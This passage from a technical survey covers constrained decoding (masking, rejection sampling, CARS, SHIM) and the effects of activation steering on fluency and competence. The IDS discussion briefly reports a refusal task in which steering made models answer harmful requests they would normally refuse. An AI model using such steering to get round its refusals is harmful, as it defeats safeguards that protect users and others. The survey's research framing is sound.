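All these limits are relative to the reference model, so they help only if that model rarely produces the harmful output. If 1 per cent of its answers are dangerous and the reward model scores those answers highest, best-of-16 will return a dangerous answer about 15 per cent of the time and best-of-256 about 92 per cent.

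## Masking tokens or rejecting whole outputs

Goals that allow no exceptions need a hard constraint instead of a KL penalty. A program can enforce one by masking forbidden tokens, as in the soup example, or by rejecting whole outputs that fail a test. Rejection makes the smallest possible change to the distribution of whole outputs, as measured by KL divergence. Masking makes the smallest possible change at each token, but these changes can add up to a much larger one than necessary.

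### A barrier condition for every token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) introduced the Keio University filter, which applies a barrier condition to the text instead of to a hidden state. A classifier gives the text so far a score s, which is negative if the text is unacceptable. The filter allows a token only if the text with that token added would score at least γ · s, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. This is the usual barrier condition with γ = 1 − α.

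With γ = 0, the filter works as a blocklist, since it forbids only tokens that would make the score negative. With γ = 1, it forbids every token that would lower the score. At γ = 0.4, the next token may lower a text's score from 0.8 to 0.32, but no further. The filter can therefore block a token even when the resulting text would still be acceptable, because a sharp drop may mean that the text will become unacceptable later.

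Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that masking and rescaling gives the closest next-token distribution that always meets the condition. They used a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter argument. Let A be the total reference probability of the allowed tokens and M the masked distribution, so that M equals P/A for every allowed token. For any Q that uses only allowed tokens,

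KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||M) − ln A.

As with the tilted distribution, only the first term depends on Q, so masking gives the smallest possible KL, −ln A. In the soup example A was 0.9, which gives the 0.105 nats found there. The proof works for any rule that forbids tokens, including a grammar.

In practice, the filter checks tokens in order of their reference probability, stops once it has found 30 that are allowed, and drops the rest, including any allowed ones. This saves computing time, but the result is no longer exactly the closest distribution.

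### How well the filter works

The 2025 experiment used Llama 3 8B and a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. The score was the classifier's probability for "positive" minus the larger of its probabilities for "negative" and "neutral". Miyaoka and Inoue took the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, choosing openings that scored as positive but had led Llama to write continuations that did not. Llama then generated up to 30 more tokens, and GPT-5-mini rated the results.

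| γ | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness (0–1) | Positiveness (0–1) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The filter made the text more positive at every setting. Miyaoka and Inoue also see a trade-off between positiveness and light intervention, controlled by γ, but the figures hardly support this below γ = 1. Between 0 and 0.8, positiveness barely changes, and naturalness falls, rises and falls again. With only 50 openings and no error bars, these differences could easily be chance. At γ = 1, the text was much more positive than at the other settings, but the filter blocked about 28 times as many tokens as at γ =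 0, and one text ended in a string of hashtags. The 2025 paper describes γ = 1 as equivalent to a blocklist, but by its own condition, γ = 0 is the blocklist.

The number of blocked tokens is a poor measure of how much the filter changes the model's output, because a token the model would have chosen half the time counts the same as one it would almost never choose. The filter keeps searching until it has 30 allowed tokens, so many of the tokens it blocks are probably unlikely ones. Adding up −ln A over all the tokens in a text would measure the deviation better, but the paper does not report this.

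The 2024 test used 100 continuations of one sentence opening. The blocklist blocked 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7. A stricter rule might block fewer tokens in total because it keeps the text away from the boundary, where many continuations are unacceptable. But in the 2025 results, γ = 0.2 and 0.6 blocked fewer tokens than the blocklist, while 0.4 and 0.8 blocked more.

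A more basic problem is that the classifier was trained to judge complete messages, but the filter applies it after every token. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the filter might stop at "clumsy". The guarantee also covers only the classifier's score. Although all the filtered texts had to satisfy the classifier, their average positiveness as rated by GPT-5-mini was below 0.4 at every setting except γ = 1. Filtering for tone may also change what the text claims.

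### Looking a few tokens ahead

A second version of the filter tests blocks of three tokens instead of single tokens. It draws blocks from the reference model, discards those that fail the barrier condition, and continues until K have passed. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by the reference model's probability for each block.

This last step counts the probabilities twice, because likely blocks already appear more often among the draws. If K is large, a block twice as likely as another is picked about four times as often. The filter therefore favours predictable text, which may raise its naturalness scores.

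Miyaoka and Inoue compared this version with the blockwise selection that Mudgal and colleagues used, which returns the highest-scoring of K blocks. With K = 2, 30 per cent of the texts from blockwise selection were not positive, compared with none from the filter, and naturalness was 0.59 for blockwise selection and 0.72 for the filter. With K = 5, neither method produced a non-positive text, and the naturalness scores were close, at 0.70 for blockwise selection and 0.73 for the filter. The filter took at most about half as long per token.

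The filter has an advantage when K is small because it keeps drawing until it finds acceptable blocks, whereas blockwise selection has to return the best of K even if all of them are bad. Both methods scored far higher for naturalness than unfiltered Llama did in the first experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so comparing scores between the two experiments would be unwise.

### When small steps add up to a large change

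Masking is optimal for each token, but not for the whole output. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar allows 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

Both digits are allowed at the first step, so masking changes nothing there. But if the first digit is 0, the grammar requires the other four to be 0 too. Masking therefore produces 00000 half the time.

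| | Reference model | Masking | Closest valid distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string that starts with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each other string that starts with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from the reference model (nats) | 0 | 1.39 | 0.63 |

The chain rule shows where the extra deviation comes from. Masking adds no KL at the first digit, but after a 0 it has to force four digits, each of which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This happens half of the time, so the average is 1.39 nats. The closest valid distribution starts with 0 less often, which adds 0.47 nats at the first digit but reduces the average from the forced digits to 0.16 nats.

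*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same effect in an online shop. A customer asks for soccer shoes, but the shop has only used ones. The model starts with "soccer" 60 per cent of the time and would usually continue with "shoes", but the mask blocks that word and leaves only "gloves". With masking, the model therefore recommends soccer gloves 60 per cent of the time and used soccer shoes 36 per cent of the time, although without it the model assigns the used shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves.

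### The factor that masking leaves out

To get the closest valid distribution, we need to know how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token, given that the finished output is valid, is

P(token | prefix) · Φ(prefix + token) / Φ(prefix),

where Φ is the probability that the reference model will finish with a valid output if it continues from that point without a mask. In the example, Φ is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The two digits start out equally likely, so their corrected probabilities are 1/17 and 16/17.

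Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this factor future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. Masking treats it as 1 for every allowed token, and they show that masking is exact only if future validity is the same for all of them. A rule that only bans a rare word comes close to meeting this condition, but a grammar with nested brackets often does not, because an opening bracket may be allowed now but make a valid ending much less likely.

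With Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between the distribution produced by masking and the closest valid distribution was between 0.17 and 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1, for small sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. For balanced brackets with a length of 16 and a maximum depth of 3, it reached 0.996, so the two distributions had almost no overlap. This case is extreme because the unconstrained model wrote a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

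Many systems speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check. Nie and colleagues prove that this doesn't remove the bias masking introduces, because the checking step reproduces the masked distribution.

Computing future validity exactly is usually impractical. For general context-free grammars, which describe the syntax of most programming languages, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An estimate that looks one token ahead takes little compute, but it reduced the distance by only 14 per cent in a further test on brackets and increased it for some JSON formats.

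Masking can still be better than no constraint. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking the final answer generally improves performance if the model's reasoning stays the same, because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. A badly chosen valid answer may be more useful than one a program cannot read.

### Rejecting whole outputs

Rejection sampling avoids the bias without computing future validity. The program draws complete outputs from the reference model until one passes the test, then returns it. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that conditioning on the constraint in this way is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all valid outputs.

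Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that the result is exactly the closest valid distribution. The proof for masking works here too, with whole outputs in place of tokens. Let a be the acceptance rate, the probability that a random output from the reference model is valid, and let V be the distribution of accepted outputs. For any Q that produces only valid outputs,

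KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||V) − ln a.

Any method that always meets the constraint has a KL of at least −ln a, and rejection sampling reaches this minimum. In the 17-string example, a is 17/32, so the minimum is 0.63 nats. Masking exceeds it by about 0.75 nats, which rejection sampling avoids.

Rejection sampling only needs to check finished outputs, so it suits tests that make little sense on a fragment. The sentiment classifier, for example, could judge complete texts instead of half-sentences.

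The drawback is the number of discarded samples. The average number of draws is 1/a, which grows exponentially with the smallest possible KL, from about 2 at 0.63 nats to about 22,000 at 10 nats. Unlike best-of-n, the method has no fixed number of draws.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which Llama-3.1-8B writes test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar. At that rate, each valid file takes about 250 draws, although an estimate from two successes is very rough.

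Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that long outputs make the problem worse. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a 500-token output is valid only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

Drawing outputs under the mask and then correcting the bias takes as many draws on average as plain rejection. Ye and colleagues multiply together the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step and keep the output with a probability equal to the product, which corrects the bias exactly. The product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the strings that start with 1, so the overall chance of keeping an output is 17/32, the same as for plain rejection. However, every draw is valid, so a program that reaches its limit can still return a valid output. Ye and colleagues then draw a further batch and choose from it in proportion to these products,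 which reduces the remaining bias.

Training can make valid outputs more common. Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing", but only 0.23 per cent of Gemma-2B's outputs contained it. They trained a copy of the model to approximate a target distribution, the valid one closest to the original model's, then applied rejection sampling to the copy. This raised the acceptance rate to 41.6 per cent, but the distribution of accepted texts differed slightly from the target. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts differed much more from the target, with "amazing" usually near the beginning.

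Kim and colleagues also prove that training cannot always replace rejection. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, for some constraints no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce the closest valid distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on, rewarding good complete outputs and using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

### Keeping a record of dead ends

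Plain rejection sampling keeps no record of failed outputs, so it may repeat the same error hundreds of times. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARS, which records prefixes that cannot lead to a valid output and never generates them again.

CARS first draws an output without a mask. At each position up to the first error, it uses the grammar to find and record every next token that would make a valid ending impossible, including those the model didn't choose. For each recorded prefix and the shorter prefixes leading to it, it stores the probability that the model will avoid every known dead end from there. It uses these values to adjust the token probabilities in the next draw. If the finished output is valid, CARS returns it. Otherwise, it tries again.

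Suppose the first draw in the 17-string example begins with 01. CARS records 01 as a dead end, which removes 8 of the 32 strings. The other 24 remain equally likely, so the chance of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the acceptance rate rises from 17/32 to 17/24. Once CARS has also recorded 001, 0001 and 00001, the chance of starting with 0 is 1/17 and every draw is valid.

Even the first output CARS returns follows the closest valid distribution exactly. CARS records only invalid prefixes, so removing them leaves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged.

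An older exact method, adaptive rejection sampling (ARS), records only the error that occurred. After one failed attempt in a small grammar for sums such as 1+0+1, ARS removed 9 per cent of the total probability and CARS removed 63 per cent. CARS took 440 draws to produce 100 valid XML files, while neither plain rejection nor ARS managed this within 2,000.

CARS works poorly when errors do not share a prefix. If a constraint requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a huge number of possible openings. On one SQL test-file task, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid outputs within 2,000 draws with the Qwen models.

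An earlier method, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), keeps a similar record but draws every output under the mask. All its outputs are valid, but the early ones are biased. In the 17-string example, its first output is 00000 half the time, as with ordinary masking. The bias disappears only as the record grows, which can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target distribution than 100 from masking.

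Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp differently, as a method that rejects invalid outputs and is therefore exact. Their own method, AprAD, is a compromise that usually goes back only a few tokens after an error instead of starting again. They tested it on a simulated model that writes three-letter strings, with only 4 of the 27 possible strings allowed. Masking had a KL of 0.18 nats and called the model 1.7 times per token of output. AprAD had a KL of 0.05 nats with 2.1 calls per token, and their version of ASAp had a KL of almost zero with 3.6 calls.

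### Revising a valid output

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with an output written under the mask and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the program keeps the beginning of the current output, rewrites the rest under the mask, and randomly accepts or rejects the new version. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which each version depends only on the previous one. The acceptance rule ensures that the distribution of outputs approaches the closest valid distribution as the number of steps grows.

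In the simplest variant, the program rewrites the whole output at each step. It divides each output's probability under the reference model by its probability under masking, which gives 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the strings that start with 1. The chance of accepting a new version is its ratio divided by the current version's ratio, capped at 1. The program therefore always accepts a change from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step and 0.16 after two. After ten steps it is 0.059, almost 1/17.

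On a set of program-synthesis tasks, ten steps of this variant reduced the KL by an average factor of 5 compared with masking. Variants that kept part of the old output reduced it by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4. Every version of the output is valid, so the user can stop at any time, but has no indication of how many steps are enough.

Getting closer to the target distribution did not always give more useful outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the SQLite files as starting points for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many varied inputs. Fuzzing reached 28.3 per cent of the program's branches with files from masking and 33.7 per cent with files from the best Markov chain variant. Among the three Markov chain variants, however, those with a higher KL reached slightly more branches.

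Parys and colleagues compared the main methods by having Llama-3.1-8B generate molecules of a given chemical class and write SQL queries to answer 1,034 questions about databases.

| Method | Draws for 100 valid molecules | Draws per SQL query | SQL queries with the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Plain rejection | 793 | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| ARS | 220 | 1.39 | 57.4% |
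| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 1,000 | 10.00 | 56.9% |

The three exact methods have almost the same accuracy on SQL because they sample from the same distribution. Masking is about five percentage points less accurate, and CARS avoids that loss with only 11 per cent more draws. The model usually writes a valid SQL query on its first or second attempt, so exact sampling needs few draws. CARS also produced the most diverse molecules, though by a small margin.

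### Learning the correction in advance

If many requests use the same grammar, estimating future validity once and reusing the estimate may take less computation. Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, uses information that masking software already has. The parser tracks the position in the grammar, and the lexer tracks how much of the current symbol the model has written. After the letters "bv", for example, the lexer's state may limit the options to the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr".

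SHIM's training data comes from 1,000 outputs drawn from the model without a mask and run through the parser. Each token's record contains the parser state, the lexer state, the token itself and whether the finished output was valid. A logistic regression or small neural network then learns to predict validity from the two states and the token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still applies, so every finished output remains valid.

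The correction is approximate because SHIM learns only the average chance of a valid ending for each parser and lexer state. Two prefixes can share the same states but have different meanings, which lead the model to continue them differently.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured KL from the closest valid distribution to each method's distribution:

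| Method | Average KL (nats) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression is slightly faster than masking, despite the extra calculation. Özgü and colleagues think it avoids choices that force the model into long endings. In their small comparison of running times, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output, and CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output.

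These KL figures probably understate how much masking distorts the output. The comparison covers only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 samples from the unconstrained model, and rescales each method's probabilities to that set. But masking does the most damage when it promotes outputs that the model would almost never write, and such outputs are unlikely to appear in the sample. The comparison would also miss any similar errors by SHIM.

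The evidence on larger grammars is thin. The logistic regression had a lower KL than masking on three of four SQL queries, but a higher one (0.375 nats compared with 0.251) on the only query that joined two tables. SHIM also needs enough valid examples to learn from. On the SQLite task, with an acceptance rate of 0.4 per cent, its 1,000 training outputs would include only about four valid files.

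## What small interventions do to fluency and competence

Masking and rejection use the probabilities that the unsteered model computes, but pushing a hidden state disturbs the computation itself. This can make the text less fluent and the model less competent at tasks unrelated to the goal, such as arithmetic.

### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Prompts have a limited length and use a fixed vocabulary, so text can put a model into only a finite number of hidden states, scattered through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model to a state that no prompt produces. The proof covers random vectors as well as the usual ones, which are made from contrasting prompts. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's state exactly at one token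 will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

They also ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it recovered the prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token whenever the states were steered. Even with strong steering, the closest match was usually the original prompt. Steering therefore moves a prompt's states into the empty space between the states that prompts produce, rather than turning them into another prompt's states.

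The theorem does not prove that steering damages text. It is about exact matches, so it applies even to a push too small to change a single word. Damage presumably depends on how far the steered state is from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

*Why Steering Works* proposes that steering reduces competence by moving hidden states away from where they ordinarily lie. It assumes that ordinary states lie close to a thin region of the space, and that later layers process states outside this region less reliably because they rarely encountered such states in training. It measures competence as the total probability that the model gives to two suitable answers, one with the target trait and one without. Competence was highest near zero steering strength, then declined gradually and levelled off. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors and for changes to the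 weights. Formulas based on the assumption fit these curves well, but this is only indirect evidence for the explanation.

### When the push drowns out the prompt

Most models rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. Suppose two prompts produce the states (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of each, they become (103, 4) and (96, 3). After rescaling to length 1, both are close to (1, 0.04), so the two prompts produce nearly the same logits.

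Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that next-token probabilities approach a fixed distribution as steering strength grows. This distribution depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. In their experiments, very strong steering towards joy put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely next tokens.

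Weaker pushes can reduce competence by diverting attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied pushes to the queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 normally received 80 per cent of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and did so more as its strength increased.

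Blocking all the shifts in attention that steering caused preserved competence but also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues removed only the parts of the push that moved attention away from the important tokens. This cut the loss of competence by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95 per cent of the steering effect. The result is good evidence that diverted attention causes much of the damage from this kind of steering.

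### Errors that build up, and loops

Later tokens depend on any odd word the model has already written and on the information stored from altered hidden states. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small interventions can therefore compound across layers and tokens. Its method changes the stored information only once, after the model has read the prompt.

The amount of build-up may depend on how often one intervenes. *VERS* (2026) tests a method that reduces expressions of doubt in a reasoning model's answers by editing hidden states only at certain breaks in the text. About 1 per cent of tokens come directly after an edited break. When the same answers were run through the model with and without the edits, the probabilities of these tokens differed by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of the other tokens, which the edits could affect only through stored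 information, changed very little. Repetition decreased over the course of the steered answers.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8 per cent of cases, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic, although the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often.

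Repetition is harder to escape because a fixed intervention favours the same words at every step, and a language model tends to keep repeating a phrase once it has appeared a few times. When steered towards the concept "carrot", SmolLM3-3B kept repeating the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

### A comparison of five methods

That example comes from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, who tested how much fluency each method costs. They compared prompting, fine-tuning on example sentences and three ways of steering hidden states:

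- ITI adds a vector derived from a classifier.
- CAA adds the average difference between two sets of hidden states.
- Linear AcT learns a linear function that moves ordinary states towards the target states.

The experiments used SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. In the first task, the models had to write about one of 60 concepts in response to general prompts such as "Tell a story". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. In the second task, the models had to write non-toxic continuations of prompts designed to elicit toxic text.

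A larger model, OLMo2-32B, rated the results from 0 to 2. The researchers also rated a sample of the texts without knowing which method had produced them, and gave the same fluency score as OLMo2-32B in 1,004 of 1,188 cases.

On the base models, whenever steering introduced the concept, fluency dropped substantially and the text often ignored the prompt. Of the three steering methods, CAA had the best balance, but prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concept more reliably and with better fluency. However, all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did.

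On the instruction-tuned models, steering barely introduced the concepts. Most of the texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, so they were fluent only because the steering had failed. Toxicity still fell at least slightly. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger.

Instruction-tuned models may still be steerable despite these results. The prompts in the first task asked for something other than the target concept, and these models are trained to follow the prompt. The study also reports only one result for each method and model, so stronger steering might have worked. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found some evidence that steering can affect instruction-tuned models more than base models. Replacing hidden states changed the logits more in instruction-tuned models, and steering was ineffective on a base model with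 270 million parameters.

### Feature steering on Llama

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool finds and adjusts sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish examples of it. The researchers tried 14 goals, such as "be funny" and "be concise", on 171 multiple-choice MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

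| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it substantially reduced coherence and accuracy. The damage varied by goal. With the 8B model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8 per cent, while steering towards "educational" reduced it to 24.7 per cent, about the level of random guessing.

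Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. This is convincing for the 8B model, but on the 70B model prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. It may have done little harm there mainly because it barely changed the model's behaviour.

This evidence is small-scale and covers only one tool at its default strength, and a weaker setting might do much less damage. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from formatting, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

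### What each measure of fluency misses

Researchers often check fluency with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The probabilities usually come from a second, unsteered model, since a steered model may assign high probability to its own strange text.

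Low perplexity shows that text is predictable, but predictable text can still be bad. Suppose a 100-token text starts with ten ordinary tokens that have a surprisal of 3 nats each, then repeats them nine times at 0.05 nats per token. The average is 0.345 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.4. If the text had continued normally at 3 nats per token, its perplexity would have been 20. Steering has a milder form of this effect when it makes a model use more common words and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity but makes the text duller.

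Macocco and colleagues give some examples, with perplexities computed with OLMo2-13B. The last column is the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), calculated from the texts for this report.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 |
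| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

Across 48 combinations of model and method, the judge's fluency scores had a correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio. The ratio did well because steering failed mainly by causing repetition. But it would also give a perfect score to a list of unrelated words, and it tends to fall as texts get longer, since words like "the" have to recur. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect the subtler faults of better steering methods.

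A large change in perplexity from the unsteered model, in either direction, is a reason to read the text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering made some models repeat themselves, which kept perplexity low, while others became incoherent. Qwen2.5 started to insert Chinese tokens, and its perplexity rose above 2,400. Gemma-2-2B's perplexity fell by about a tenth with stronger steering. The paper describes this as a possible improvement in coherence, but the drop could also mean that the text had only become more predictable.

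Model judges can detect loops and nonsense, but a 0-to-2 scale is too coarse to capture slightly duller prose, and instruction-tuned models already scored close to 2. Scores also depend on the prompts and instructions. For example, the token filter received very different naturalness ratings in two experiments.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning measure competence, but they can miss damage to writing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 reduced MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths degraded open-ended text. Errors can't build up when a model answers with a single letter. Such tests may also rarely trigger a filter such as BarrierSteer.

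### Keeping the push within the normal range

*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the steering strength separately for each token, using the spread of normal hidden states. IDS first collects states from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and reduces them to the few directions that explain 40 per cent of the variation. It then measures how far a new state is from their average using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the collected states vary less. IDS applies the largest push that keeps the new state within the distance that covers 95 per cent of the collected states. If no push along the steering vector can bring the state that close, IDS applies the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompts well.

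IDS limits how far it pushes a state but does not minimise the push. Suppose, in one dimension, that the desired states have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 95 per cent of them lie between about 6.1 and 13.9. A push of 2.1 would bring a state at 4 into this range, but IDS pushes it by 9.9, to the far edge.

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with CAA and with MERA, which uses the quadratic program's one-line formula to raise a score to a set threshold. The table shows their results for open-ended text, averaged over six models and three tasks. The steering score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and is negative if steering made things worse.

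| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

IDS gained a lot of control for a small increase in perplexity. The gain came almost entirely from two tasks, on hallucination and short-sighted choices. The third, the refusal task, was to make models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. There, CAA at strength 1 had nearly the same steering score as IDS (0.84 compared with 0.86) and a lower perplexity. Perplexity was the only measure of text quality, so the results don't show whether the text became duller.

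Most of MERA's problems occurred in the refusal task, where its text often collapsed into fragments. Its threshold came from a dataset of spam messages and may have been badly wrong for this task, in which case even the smallest push that reached it could be far too large.

On Gemma-2-2B, MERA multiplied the steering vector by an average of 0.28 in the refusal task, compared with 0.12 for IDS. Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to this greater strength. But MERA's averages on the other two tasks were 0.27 and 0.28, and the text remained normal, so a strength that is safe for one vector can ruin the text with another.

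### Gradual damage or a threshold?

The best evidence for gradual damage comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues. They proved that, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, weak steering increases the prediction error on ordinary text in proportion to the square of the steering strength. The formula is the earlier half-variance approximation for KL, averaged over contexts. They then measured the prediction error of eleven real language models on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the error rose smoothly as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths. The gradual decline in *Why Steering Works* is further evidence of gradual damage.

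In studies of generated text, the decline in quality looks more like a threshold effect. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the text changed little up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 for most emotions, then got worse. Human and model ratings started to fall at about the same point. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) reports stable quality up to a strength of 5 and a sharp drop at 20, but it tested no strengths in between. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence test at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3, and only 4 passed at strength 5. The paper cautions that this does not establish a sudden transition.

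These results are compatible. If damage grows with the square of the strength, the damage at strength 5 is a sixteenth of the damage at 20, which could easily be too small for a rough quality score to detect. The change looks even sharper in long answers. Suppose that at strength 1 each token has a 0.01 per cent chance of starting a loop or some other lasting failure, and that this chance grows with the square of the strength. A 200-token answer then fails 2 per cent of the time at strength 1, 39 per cent at strength 5 and 87 per cent at strength 10. A one-token answer at strength 5 would fail only 0.25 per cent of the time.

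The damage to the model's probabilities therefore seems to begin with even weak steering and grow smoothly as the steering gets stronger. The text often stays readable up to some strength and then deteriorates quickly. That strength varies with the model, the steering vector and the length of the answer, so no single strength is safe in every case.

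## What small interventions do to diversity

Steering can make a model's answers more alike even when each one is still fluent. If a steered model is asked ten times for a story about the sea and writes ten versions of the same story, each may be well written, and the loss of variety shows only when the stories are compared.

### Three kinds of variety

People use "diversity" for the variety of words within one answer, the variety among a model's answers to one prompt, and the variety among the answers that different users receive, perhaps from different models. These can change independently. A model that gives everyone the same richly worded poem uses varied words, but its answers don't vary. If ten people each use a different model, and each model always writes the same poem of its own, the ten people get ten different poems even though no model varies its answers.

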